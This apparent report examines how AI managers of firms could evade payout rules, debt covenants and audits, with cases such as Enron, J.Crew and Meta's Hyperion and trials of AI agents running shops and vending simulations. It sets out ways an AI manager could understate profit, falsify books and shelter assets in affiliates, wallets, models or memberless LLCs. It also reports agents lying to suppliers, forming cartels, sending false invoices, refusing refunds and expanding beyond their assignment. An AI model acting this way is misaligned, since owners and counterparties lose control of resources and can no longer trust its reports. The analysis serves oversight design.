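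The effect later reverses. Suppose the firm earns 130 a year before depreciation and pays out 30 percent of its profit. If it depreciates its machines over seven years, it pays 30 every year. If it depreciates them over three, it pays 18 a year for three years and then 39 a year for four. Both schedules total 210, but after three years the faster one has left managers with an extra 36. They could waste it before the higher payouts begin, or postpone those payouts by buying more machines and depreciating them quickly too.

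A provision is a deduction from profit for a cost that the firm expects but hasn't yet paid, such as a legal claim or a repair under warranty. Managers who set aside too much can add the excess back to profit in a later year when they want to report more. Because provisions depend on forecasts, it's hard to prove at the time that they're too large.

A firm that spends 40 on development can expense it, deducting all 40 from this year's profit, or capitalize it, recording an asset and deducting the cost over several years. International standards require firms to capitalize development costs once a project passes certain tests, including technical feasibility, but managers supply much of the evidence for those tests. American rules require firms to expense most research and development, with exceptions for some software.

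Managers can also delay recording revenue. A firm paid in advance records it only as it delivers the goods or service, so its managers might hold back a shipment until January or estimate that more of a long contract remains unfinished.

The prices that related companies charge each other can move profit permanently from one to the other. If an AI-run firm pays 140 for computing services worth 100, its profit falls by 40 and the supplier's rises by 40. The cash also leaves the firm, so the arrangement helps the manager only if it also controls the supplier. The transaction cancels out in accounts that combine the two companies, but a payout rule that applies to one legal entity is based only on that entity's profit.

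### A payout rule and a covenant together

Debt can discourage some of these choices because lenders often want the firm to report high earnings. Suppose a firm has EBITDA of 130 and depreciation of 30, so its profit is 100, ignoring interest and tax. It must pay out 30 percent of that profit. It owes 480, and a covenant limits its debt to 4 times EBITDA. It has also spent 40 on development, which it capitalized and will start to write off next year.

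| Accounting choice | EBITDA | Profit | Payout | Debt as a multiple of EBITDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the changes below | 130 | 100 | 30 | 3.7 |
| Add 40 of depreciation | 130 | 60 | 18 | 3.7 |
| Expense the 40 of development | 90 | 60 | 18 | 5.3 |
| Capitalize the 40, then write it off this year | 130 | 60 | 18 | 3.7 |

Extra depreciation cuts the payout by 12 without affecting the covenant, because EBITDA excludes depreciation. Expensing development cuts the payout by the same amount but lowers EBITDA enough to breach the covenant. Delaying revenue or overpaying a related supplier would also lower EBITDA. A provision normally would too, but many loan contracts let borrowers add unusual charges back to EBITDA, so the covenant no longer limits their use.

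The last row shows how much the label matters. The firm spends the same 40 and reports the same profit as in the row above, but it calls the deduction amortization. An auditor should ask why the firm recorded an asset that was worth nothing by the end of the year.

The covenant is a strong check only when the firm is close to the limit. With debt of 480, EBITDA must be at least 120, so accounting choices can cut the payout only from 30 to 27. With debt of 300, EBITDA could fall to 75 and the payout to 13.5. Firms with large free cash flow and little debt, which worried Jensen most, would have the most freedom to understate their profit.

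Lenders can close the depreciation loophole by also requiring a minimum net worth. Adding 40 of depreciation and paying 12 less in dividends would reduce the firm's net worth by 28. But if its net worth was well above the minimum, this covenant would not constrain its managers either.

### Profits adjusted upward for lenders

Earnings management is the use of such accounting choices to reach a desired figure. The debt covenant hypothesis predicts that managers will do this to avoid breaching the limits in their loan agreements. Dichev and Skinner (2002), in *Large–Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, tested this with a database of private loan agreements that recorded the actual limits. If managers avoid breaches, unusually few firms should report figures that narrowly breach a limit, and unusually many should report figures that narrowly meet it.

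They found clear support for the hypothesis. They also found that lenders set covenants tightly, as early warnings, and that firms often breached them without being in serious trouble. But a cluster of firms just inside the limit doesn't show whether they got there by adjusting their accounts or by other means, such as selling an asset or cutting costs.

In *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?*, Bordeman and Demerjian (2022) repeated the study and found similar results, although these depended partly on the width of the ranges they used to group firms by distance from the limit. They also found support for the hypothesis in data from 2000 to 2019, but not when they looked at the most common financial covenants. Some limits may not push reported earnings upward, so owners can't count on covenants to offset a manager's reason to understate profit.

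The evidence on dividend targets is weaker. *Do firms manage earnings to meet dividend thresholds?* (Daniel, Denis and Naveen, 2008) found that dividend-paying firms tended to raise reported earnings that would otherwise have fallen short of the expected dividend. Only firms with debt did so, which makes sense because loan contracts often limit dividends to an amount based on earnings.

Kim, Lee and Lie, in *Dividend Stickiness, Debt Covenants, and Earnings Management*, used nearly the same sample, large American companies from 1992 to 2005, but reached a different conclusion. Managers also dislike reporting a fall in profit. If a firm earned 100 last year, paid a dividend of 90 and would now report 80, it has two reasons to raise the figure, to cover the dividend and to match last year's profit. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for the second reason, the dividend no longer had a clear effect,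 apart from a weak one in heavily indebted firms. Firms whose earnings fell short were more likely to cut the dividend.

Dividend restrictions produce less manipulation than other covenants, probably because a manager can satisfy them by paying smaller dividends. A manager who wants to keep cash loses nothing by doing so. A mandatory payout removes this option, so the manager has more reason to change the profit figure.

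### Profits adjusted downward under payout rules

A Chinese rule of October 2008 provides the most direct test. To sell new shares, a listed company had to have paid cash dividends over three years totaling at least 30 percent of its average annual profit. A company with an average profit of 100 that had paid out 27 could qualify by paying another 3 or by lowering its average profit to 90.

*(Un)intended consequences of a mandatory dividend payout regulation for earnings management* (Welker, Ye and Zhang, 2017) compares discretionary accruals at affected companies and others before and after the rule. Discretionary accruals are the part of profit not explained by cash receipts or the normal course of business. Companies with payout ratios between 20 and 30 percent lowered these accruals by about 1 percent of total assets relative to the comparison group, and did not raise dividends. Companies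 that paid something but less than 20 percent did raise dividends, presumably because they were too far from the limit to reach it through accounting.

Companies that wanted to offer new shares to existing shareholders also needed a return on equity of at least 6 percent, and this rule seems to have restrained the understatement of earnings. Welker and colleagues found the downward adjustment in companies with returns of 8 percent or more, but no significant adjustment in those closer to the minimum or below it. This supports the idea behind the covenant example that an earnings minimum can protect a payout based on earnings.

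However, the adjustment was concentrated in fast-growing companies that were short of cash and wanted to raise more, unlike the companies with surplus cash in Jensen's theory. The study shows that managers can defeat a payout rule by lowering reported profit, but not how often managers with surplus cash to waste would do so.

The profit handover that China imposed on central state enterprises in 2007 is closer to the case of a manager with surplus cash. Guo Yannan and Li Haonan (2020), writing in the Chinese *Journal of Finance and Economics*, estimate that a handover rate of 10 percent lowered return on equity by about 2 percentage points in the listed companies of affected groups, against a sample average of 6.9 percent, and that the fall was greater in larger companies. The payout cannot explain the fall, because return on equity is calculated from profit before any distribution.

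Guo and Li attribute the fall to managers who moved profit out of the state's reach, but their evidence for this is less convincing than their evidence that profit fell. Their measure rises when a firm overproduces or cuts spending such as advertising, both of which usually make profit look higher. The financial crisis also began soon after the handover. The result held when they excluded exporters, but the crisis may have hurt state enterprises in ways the comparison missed.

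Enterprises could apparently also pay less than the stated rate. Guo and Li note that China's large oil groups paid about 10 percent of their net profit in 2012, when their rate was 15 percent. They suggest that bargaining with officials may be one reason for such shortfalls.

The state calculates its share from each group's combined profit, so a group gains little by moving profit between its wholly owned companies. It can still keep more cash by paying less to outside shareholders. *State Controlling Shareholders and Payout Policy* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that as the handover rate rose, listed companies in these groups cut their dividends, lent more to other group companies and traded more with them. In the median group, the dividends withheld from outside shareholders offset about 26 percent of what the state took. *State-owned asset management reform and corporate cash holdings*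 (Liang, Dong and Sun, 2022) found that listed central state enterprises also held more cash after the reform, although a payout rule should reduce cash holdings.

Results for local state enterprises are more favorable. Wan Congying, Huang Mengmeng and Huang Sujian (2022) found that a similar handover improved the performance of listed local enterprises between 2005 and 2016, mainly by limiting their deals with controlling shareholders. They found no significant effect on conflicts between managers and shareholders, which a payout rule for an AI manager would have to address.

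An AI manager's targets may matter as much as the payout rule. A manager told to maximize its bank balance would gain from understating profit, but one told to maximize reported profit would lower its score by doing so, so its owners should worry more about overstatement.

### Auditors, other payout bases and tax authorities

Outside auditors can reject an asset life of three years if similar machines last ten. They have more trouble objecting to a choice of five years over seven, because accounting standards allow a range of reasonable estimates. An AI manager could search the standards for every permitted choice that lowered reported profit, and an auditor might have no grounds to reject any of them individually. Owners could write asset lives and other accounting methods into the payout rule, so that the manager couldn't change them without permission.

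Yang Hualing and Song Chang (2019) found that audits by the Chinese state significantly reduced inflated revenue at listed companies controlled by central enterprises. Of 20 central enterprises whose audit results the government published in 2017, nearly nine in ten had inflated revenue. This is good evidence that audits can change reported figures, but these managers were overstating their results. Auditors may look less hard for understatement, since investors seldom sue over it. Audits also depend on genuine records, and an AI manager that controls the books might falsify them.

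Depreciation and most provisions would not affect a payout based on operating cash flow. If the firm in the example collected 130 in cash, a payout of 23 percent would take about the same 30, whatever life the managers chose for the machine. But cash-flow statements generally count expensed development as an operating cost and capitalized development as an investment, so expensing 40 of development costs would still reduce the payout by about 9.

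Managers can also change how the business operates. Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, found evidence that firms trying to avoid a reported loss offered discounts to increase sales and produced more goods than they needed, which spread fixed costs over more units. Both tactics can raise this year's profit while reducing operating cash flow. If payouts depended on cash flow, an AI manager could use these tactics, or pay suppliers early, to pay out less while still reporting a good profit. Such tactics can cost the owners more than a misleading accounting entry because they waste real resources.

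Reported revenue is harder to shrink than reported profit because it doesn't depend on estimates of costs. A payout of 7.5 percent of revenue takes 30 from a firm with sales of 400, even if costs rise and profit falls to zero, so such a payout has some of the same drawbacks as a fixed debt payment. The manager could still lower reported revenue by delaying sales or undercharging a related company.

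Tax authorities have a reason to look for understated profits, which investors may overlook. China merged its national and local tax offices in 2018, which made tax collection more independent of local governments. Ji Yunyang and Pan Yu (2025) found that listed companies managed their earnings less afterwards, partly because they avoided less tax. The effect was stronger in companies not owned by the state and in those with weak governance.

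Tax gives managers another reason to report less profit. With a tax rate of 25 percent and a payout of 30 percent of profit after tax, hiding 40 of profit saves the firm 10 in tax and 9 in dividends. Tax inspectors check taxable income, which can differ widely from the profit in the accounts. Many countries let firms depreciate assets faster for tax than in their accounts, and don't let them deduct many provisions until they pay the expense. A provision of 40 might therefore lower the dividend without lowering the tax bill, and the inspector would have no reason to object.

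Owners can also check the bank balance. Extra depreciation doesn't use cash, so the 12 that the firm didn't pay out should still be in its account, where a limit on cash holdings could apply to it. This works only until the manager spends the 12 on a bad project or moves it to another company.

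## Affiliates and off-balance-sheet entities

A limit on one company's bank balance doesn't cover money its manager has moved to another company, so owners need to see both sets of accounts. Accounting rules address this through consolidation, which combines the accounts of a parent company and the entities it controls as if they were one firm.

Suppose a firm has 140 in cash, no debt of its own, and a subsidiary that owns a warehouse worth 100 and owes a bank 90. The firm's separate accounts would show 140 in cash and an investment worth 10. Its consolidated accounts would show 140 in cash, a warehouse worth 100 and a debt of 90. Net worth is 150 in both, but only the consolidated accounts show the debt.

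Control usually means holding more than half the votes. Because a firm can also control an entity through contracts, American rules have a second test for variable interest entities, whose shareholders have put in too little money or lack the usual power over the business. A firm must consolidate such an entity if the firm can direct the activities that most affect the entity's results and could bear significant losses or receive significant gains. Entities that meet neither test stay outside the consolidated accounts, though the firm may have to describe its links to them in the notes.

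Managers can use outside entities to hide debts or to shelter assets, but only sheltering assets keeps resources from the owners. A firm might have 140 that its owners can take as a dividend. If an outside entity borrows 100 and the firm quietly guarantees the loan, the owners may think they are richer than they are, but they can still take the 140. If the manager instead pays 60 of the 140 to an outside entity that the manager also runs, the owners can no longer vote themselves that 60. Consolidation would correct the accounts in both cases, but it wouldn't return the 60 to the firm.

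### Enron

Under the accounting rules of the 1990s, the energy company Enron could leave a special-purpose entity out of its accounts if an independent investor controlled the entity and had put in equity of at least 3 percent of the entity's assets. In 1997 Enron used an entity called Chewco to buy out its partner in an investment fund for $383 million, so Chewco needed about $11.5 million of outside equity. A committee of Enron's board, led by William Powers, reported in 2002 that cash collateral had protected $6.6 million of this equity from loss, so Chewco had failed the test from the start.

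Enron consolidated Chewco and the fund retroactively in November 2001. That added $628 million to its reported debt for 2000 and cut that year's profit of $979 million by $91 million. The court-appointed examiner in Enron's bankruptcy concluded that proper accounting for all its structured deals would have raised its debt at the end of 2000 from $10.2 billion to $22.1 billion.

Enron's board waived the company's code of conduct so that its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, could run partnerships that traded with Enron. The Powers committee found that he made at least $30 million from them. In one deal, his family's foundation put in $25,000 and received $4.5 million about two months later. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, and Fastow later pleaded guilty to conspiracy and received a six-year prison sentence.

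Unlike Fastow, an AI manager would have no personal use for the money. But if it had run both Enron and the partnerships, it could have set the prices between them in the same way, without anyone receiving a suspicious payment.

### J.Crew's brand

J.Crew, an American clothing retailer, moved assets away from its lenders without leaving anything off its accounts. The covenants in its loan agreement bound its restricted subsidiaries but not its unrestricted ones. One set of clauses let J.Crew invest up to $250 million in a restricted foreign subsidiary that had not guaranteed the loan. Another let that subsidiary pass on whatever it received to an unrestricted subsidiary.

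In December 2016 J.Crew used these clauses together to transfer a 72 percent interest in its American trademarks, which it valued at $250 million. In 2017 an affiliate used the brand to back new notes. The company exchanged these notes, along with shares, for about $567 million of its parent's old notes. The retail business then had to pay a license fee to use the brand.

Lenders who were owed about $1.5 billion objected that the brand was their collateral. J.Crew sued in New York for a ruling that the transfer was lawful, but most of the lenders settled before the court ruled, in exchange for partial repayment and better terms. The company entered Chapter 11 in May 2020 and gave its lenders most of the shares in the reorganized business.

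Requiring consolidation would not have helped these lenders, because J.Crew still owned the subsidiary and already included it in the group's accounts. The lenders still had information about the brand but had lost their legal claim to it. The transfer gave J.Crew's owners more time, so it didn't keep resources from them, but it did weaken the creditors' threat to seize assets.

Lenders responded with terms known as J.Crew blockers. The usual version bars a borrower from transferring important intellectual property to an unrestricted subsidiary, and some also bar such a subsidiary from owning it or holding an exclusive license to it. Many also close the loophole in the pass-through clause. Borrowers can still move assets that the blocker doesn't name. In 2022 Envision Healthcare, a medical staffing company, moved most of its surgery-center business to unrestricted subsidiaries and borrowed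 against it. A ban on all transfers above a set value would be harder for an AI manager to evade than a list of protected assets.

### Meta's Hyperion data center

Off-balance-sheet borrowing can also be lawful and public. Meta (2025) announced a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl to build Hyperion, a data center campus in Louisiana, at a cost of about $27 billion. The funds put in about $7 billion in cash and own 80 percent of the venture. Meta owns the other 20 percent; it contributed land and unfinished buildings and received about $3 billion back.

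Meta will lease the whole campus for four years at a time. If it leaves within the first 16 years of operation, it may have to make a capped payment to the venture under a residual value guarantee, a promise that the campus will be worth at least a stated amount. Meta (2026) describes a later deal in El Paso, Texas, with similar terms and a guarantee that starts at about $13 billion and declines over time. If Meta left while the guaranteed amount was still $13 billion and the campus was worth $8 billion, it could owe up to $5 billion.

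Morgan Stanley arranged over $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity for the Hyperion venture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Blue Owl Seal $30 Billion Private Capital Deal for AI* (2025). None of that debt appears on Meta's balance sheet, because Meta concluded that it doesn't have the power to direct the activities that matter most to the venture's results, even though it manages construction and will be the only tenant.

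IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion article, reports that Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this conclusion but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for especially difficult judgments. Another auditor might have decided differently. The guarantee stays off the balance sheet for a separate reason. New Constructs' *Closing A New Accounting Loophole* (2026) explains that a company records such a promise as a liability only if it will probably have to pay, and that Meta and EY think this unlikely.

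Meta discloses its exposure in the notes to its financial statements. At the end of 2025, the most it could lose on the venture was $45.95 billion, including lease commitments, future funding and the guarantee, according to Hudson Labs' *Off Balance Sheet Special Purpose Vehicles at Meta, Micron and Others*. Hudson Labs also lists similar but much smaller lease vehicles at other companies, such as Union Pacific's for railroad equipment.

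The amounts have since grown. In July 2026, Meta raised its planned investment in the Hyperion campus to more than $50 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+*). The Business Times' *The huge lurking leverage of AI hyperscalers* puts Meta's future lease obligations on projects that have not yet started at about $347 billion.

Hyperion weakens two of the limits on expansion, though it doesn't shelter cash from Meta's shareholders. The venture pays for construction, so most of that spending doesn't reduce Meta's reported free cash flow, although the rent eventually will. Bondholders also have less reason to ask whether the campus is a good project if they expect Meta to pay rent or honor its guarantee. An AI manager backed by a strong parent company could expand through leases in the same way despite a strict debt limit, unless it also covered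 leases and guarantees.

### Resources in forms other than cash

An AI manager could also shelter resources by converting them into forms that owners and creditors would struggle to value or collect. These forms differ in how American accounts usually treat them and in what it takes to recover them.

| Form | Usual value in the accounts | What recovery requires |
|---|---|---|
| Bank deposit | Face value | An order to the bank |
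| Bitcoin in the firm's own wallet | Market value | The private key |
| Dollar-linked token in the firm's own wallet | About face value | The key, or an issuer able to freeze and replace the token |
| Prepaid computing power | Cost of the unused part | A refund or transfer before the manager uses it |
| Data the firm collected itself | Often nothing | A usable copy, and control of the other copies |
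| AI model the firm trained itself | Often nothing | The same |

Owners can limit the manager's control of a digital wallet by requiring two keys for each payment and giving one of them to a person. They can also keep a backup key. But if the manager creates the wallet, the owners may not know its address.

Trained models are a harder case because American firms usually have to expense research and development. If an AI manager spends the surplus of 60 on training a model, the accounts may show no asset, even if the model is worth 60 or more. To recover that value, an owner would have to sell or license the model, and might need the manager's help.

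If an AI manager sends an affiliate a copy of a model, the firm still has the original and its records may show no loss, whereas J.Crew's lenders could see that its trademark rights had been transferred. Even so, a model that earned 60 a year because nobody else had it might earn 20 once the affiliate offered the same service. A court could order the affiliate to delete its copy, but would have trouble confirming that no others remained.

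### Companies that algorithms control

A company with no human owner would be the most complete form of shelter. Bayern (2016) described how someone might create one under American limited liability company (LLC) law, which lets members arrange a company largely as they like. A person forms an LLC, adopts an operating agreement that commits the LLC to follow the decisions of some software, gives the LLC that software and then resigns as its only member. Some statutes dissolve a company that goes too long without members, but two LLCs that own each other might avoid this rule.

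The legal form matters because only a legal person can be a principal or an agent, as Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*. An LLC that follows the software's instructions can own a bank account or sue a supplier, which the software can't do alone.

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) argues that companies controlled by algorithms would make AI more dangerous. He expects them to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human controller helps most. In his view, most countries' laws already allow algorithms to control companies, governments can't tell which companies are controlled this way, and a company facing a new restriction could quickly move to another jurisdiction. States that compete for company registrations would have little reason to stop it.

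Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, replied in 2018 that a fair reading of the statutes doesn't allow an LLC to survive without members. Other critics expect judges to find some way to block the arrangement, but *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) disputes this. Courts may well side with the critics, but they can rule only on cases brought before them. A company that trades with other software and keeps its money in a digital wallet might operate for years before anyone challenged it. LoPucki's prediction about crime is more speculative, since human criminals can already hide behind shell companies.

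Suppose an AI-run firm pays an LLC with no members 60 for consulting. The firm has no shares in the LLC and no right to its profits, so the LLC meets neither consolidation test. The firm's accounts show only an expense of 60. The firm's owners could sue the LLC, but there might be nobody to question, and a judgment would be worth little without the key to the LLC's wallet.

In May 2026, software developer Justice Conder claimed that an AI agent named Manfred had formed an American LLC, obtained a federal tax number, opened an insured bank account and created a digital wallet (Claw Times, 2026). Conder, who developed the service Manfred used, said that to his company's knowledge no AI agent had done this before. He was promoting the service, so his claim is weak evidence without independent records.

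A state registration would confirm that the company exists, but not that software formed it. The Ohio Revised Code's *Articles of organization* (2021) makes a filing public notice of only a few required matters, such as the company's name. The tax number also casts doubt on how independent Manfred was, because the Internal Revenue Service normally requires an applicant to name a human as the responsible party. Banks must also identify a person who controls the company, and only Manfred's wallet would need no human name.

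### Legal remedies

Regulators tightened the consolidation rules after Enron. They replaced the 3 percent test with a broader one in 2003, and in 2009 they put more weight on who has power over the entity. Owners can use these rules by basing a required payout on the group's consolidated profit, as China does for its central state enterprises. Consolidation can apply without an identified human owner, but it requires a link between the companies, so two unrelated firms that use the same AI manager would report separately.

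Fraudulent-transfer law lets creditors, or a bankruptcy trustee acting for them, ask a court to reverse a transfer that a debtor made to hinder or defraud them. They can also ask the court to reverse a transfer for which an insolvent debtor received too little, without proving intent. Federal law generally lets a bankruptcy trustee challenge transfers made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing, and most state laws allow about four years.

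Suppose a firm with 100 in assets and 50 in debts gives 60 to an affiliate. It has only 40 left, so creditors can challenge the gift without proving the manager's intent. If the firm had started with 140, it would still have 80 and could pay its debts, so creditors would have to prove intent. The law is therefore weakest for the solvent, cash-rich firms that worried Jensen. Courts often infer intent from signs such as secrecy or a transfer to an insider, which would help creditors when software made the decision, but they haven't settled whose intent counts if no person approved the payment.

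This remedy doesn't require a human owner either, because the creditor can sue the company that received the money. But the remedy is for creditors, so shareholders who lost the 60 would usually have to sue the directors for neglecting their duties or persuade the firm to sue the recipient. Courts sometimes hold the owners of a sham company liable for its debts, but that doesn't help if the company has no owner.

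Ownership registers work only if a person can be identified as the owner. Britain requires most companies to name the individuals who hold more than a quarter of their shares or votes or otherwise control them. The United States passed a similar law in 2021 but has since narrowed it, and an LLC formed in Ohio no longer has to report its owners to the federal government, according to Terms.Law. Even a complete register would list the owner rather than the AI system making the decisions.

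Arbel and colleagues would also require by law that their proposed algorithmic corporations have identifiable human owners, so that someone could be responsible for what the AI managers did. They argue that voluntary adoption of this form will not be enough. An AI manager trying to shelter assets would have little reason to choose a form that exposed its owner. Delaware's draft may leave a gap because it allows the single member of an AI-managed company to be another company, so the chain of members might not end with a person unless the final law requires it.

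Limits on a firm's dealings with affiliates can stop a transfer before anyone has to recover it. American banking law, for example, generally limits a bank's loans to and certain other dealings with any one affiliate to 10 percent of the bank's capital, and those with all affiliates together to 20 percent. An owner could put a similar limit in the charter of an AI-run firm, and require a person's signature before the firm formed a company, opened a wallet or copied a model to someone else's computers.

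These limits can work without a human owner, but they need a definition of an affiliate. Banking law defines affiliates mainly through ownership and control by people or companies, which would miss an LLC that had no members and was directed by the firm's own AI manager. A law could instead treat two companies as affiliates if the same AI system ran both, but that would link thousands of unrelated businesses that rented the same model from one developer. A narrower test would link two companies only if the same running system, or copies working under the same instructions, could authorize payments at both.

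## Trials of AI systems managing money

Most AI systems that have run real businesses have lost money, so they have had no surplus to hide from their owners. Their trials still show how these systems spend when they have no mandatory payouts. The reason for a bad purchase is harder to determine, since the system may have misjudged it or followed an instruction to grow. Owners can deal with those problems by checking the system's work or rewriting its instructions. If it deliberately kept money against their wishes, they would need some way to compel it to return the money.

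### Anthropic's office shop

In spring 2025, the AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, named Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the refrigerator. According to the instructions that the software developer Simon Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, Claudius had to generate profits and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

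The shop lost money. Its steepest loss came when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. Claudius also turned down $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online. It gave discounts to Anthropic's employees, who were almost its only customers, announced that it would stop, and resumed within days. These look like mistakes, because turning down $85 of profit helps neither a manager that wants a larger business nor one that wants a larger bank balance. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too willing to agree to customers' requests.

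Claudius also produced false records for no apparent gain. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist, and it recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. An auditor who found such an entry in an AI manager's books could easily mistake the error for fraud.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius, the AI running the shop, used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius had better business software and had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Claudius still couldn't make payments, so it had to go through a person for every purchase. The shop expanded to New York and London, but Anthropic made that decision.

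Anthropic added another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to put pressure on Claudius. Cash set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter and told Claudius to "Build the empire." The number of discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so customers still got money back in other ways. Cash refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same weaknesses. The trial involved only one pair of agents, but it supports the earlier concern about a lender that checks an AI manager's plans with a copy of the same system.

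In December 2025, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested a similar pair of agents in their newsroom and set out to manipulate them. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agents started with $1,000 and ruined the business after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. A required payout would have protected some of an owner's money here too, because the reporters could not have persuaded the agents to spend cash they had already paid out.

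### A shop and a café

Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by the AI agent Luna, lost $13,000 in its first weeks, according to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale. It also failed to schedule its employees, so the shop closed for three days. The shop was still losing money in September, according to SFGate's account of a visit, relayed in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

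Andon Labs has also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. In its first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, as Willison notes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). The order looks more like a mistake than empire building, since the agent had no way to cook the eggs.

Luna's shop has fixed costs that resemble debt payments, but they don't test whether debt restrains an AI manager. The founders signed the lease, and Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs legally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay. If the shop ran out of money, the landlord and staff would have claims against the founders and Andon Labs, who can pay them, and Luna could stay in charge for as long as the founders wanted.

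### Bottleneck Labs' two trials

The instruction to grow matters more in a 2026 trial of an OpenAI model, described in Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*. The agent had 24 hours, $350, a working iPhone app and the instruction "Grow this business as much as possible, now." It spent $99.50 on a service that recruits people to test apps and arranged the order so that the testers had a reason to buy the app, in effect paying people to become customers. It also changed the app's price six times in the final 12 hours and ended by making it free.

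The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs reports a loss of $447, but the agent's balance fell by only $99.50. The larger figure probably includes the cost of running the model.

This agent behaved much like the hypothetical manager that puts a surplus of 60 into a bad project because sales will rise. But it was doing what its owners had asked, and nobody had told it to return money it couldn't use well. The agent also tried to buy advertising but couldn't get through the platforms' login systems, so the $250.50 left at the end is not evidence of restraint or hoarding.

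In a larger trial, Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours, and told them to make as much money as they could (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). Together they spent about $360 of their $2,100 and earned nothing from customers. Almost every agent was idle most of the time, and one, running on Meta's Muse, slept for more than 40 hours straight.

An agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to review other people's software. After email services limited its messages, it sent 50 invoices totaling $12,350 to people who had ordered nothing. In its logged reasoning, the agent described this as "a legitimate sales action." Another agent, using Grok 4.5, sent unsolicited invoices for $81. Bottleneck Labs cancelled all the invoices.

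The agents in this trial used about $2,800 of computing, which Bottleneck Labs paid for separately. That was nearly eight times what the agents spent from their bank accounts, so a limit on their cash alone would not have covered most of the resources they used. An owner who wants to limit an AI manager's resources has to include computing in its budget, or the manager can keep using computing power after a payout has emptied its account.

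### Simulated vending machines

AI systems have made large profits in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate prices, restock the machine and deal with complaints. The results below come mainly from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (late September 2026) and are averages of five or six runs per model.

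| Model | Average final balance | Conduct in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Told no lies |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Lied to suppliers and proposed or joined price cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers but rejected cartels |

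An agent that ends the year with $15,515 in the bank has been told that Andon Labs will judge it only on its final bank balance, so sending a surplus to the owner would lower its score. The test therefore can't show whether a model would hoard cash without being told to maximize its balance.

The closest thing to debt in the test is a fee of $2 a day for the machine. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than 10 days in a row. The agent's starting money would cover the fee for 250 days even if it sold nothing. GPT-6 Astra's fees for the year came to $730, less than 5 percent of its final balance. Like the covenants that restrain only troubled companies, the threat of ending the run early has little effect on an agent with plenty of cash.

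The agents' treatment of people with weaker claims is more informative. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 refused customers' requests for refunds, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 ignored such requests. This behavior fits the models of strategic default, but every unpaid refund also raised the score the agents were told to maximize, so obedience to that instruction explains it just as well.

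Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. Its lies to suppliers cost them money and may have helped the owner, but they would worry a lender. A lender that asked the same agent for a sales forecast would, like the supplier, have only the agent's figures to go on.

Conduct varies widely between models. GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying, while the title of Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) sums up that model's results as "Better Alignment, Worse Performance." Soon afterwards, the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a return to deceptive negotiation. Owners would therefore learn little about a new system from testing the one it replaced, even if both came from the same developer.

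Claude Opus 5 came closest to expanding without being asked, in a version of the test in which several agents compete. According to Inc. Russia (2026), it began selling goods wholesale to its rivals and planned to install a second machine, although its assignment covered only one. A second machine might well have increased its bank balance, and the simulated management never objected to anything the agents did. The episode shows an agent looking beyond its assignment for ways to meet its target, but doesn't show it defying its owner. The agents also knew they were in a simulation.

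### Dividing money among business units

A vending machine offers few large investments. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested models on decisions closer to those in Jensen's theory. In their benchmark, CEO-Bench, a model acts as the head of a company with several business units and decides how much of the company's resources to move between them. Four executives give the model conflicting advice, including a finance chief who worries about cash and a marketing chief who wants to expand.

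The five models nearly always produced plans that obeyed the rules, but all of them scored lowest on judging how much money to move. Common failures included following a single adviser, being too cautious when the evidence was unclear, and ignoring the effects of earlier decisions. An overly cautious model might underfund good projects, which is the opposite of the overinvestment that debt is supposed to prevent.

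The evidence is thin, because most of the models were small, such as Nemotron with 9 billion parameters, and each was run on the 13 scenarios only once. A more basic limitation of CEO-Bench as a test of free cash flow is that the model must give any money it takes from one unit to another unit, so it can't return the money to shareholders. The company's debt appears as a number in the scenario, but no lender demands payment.

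### Reports to owners

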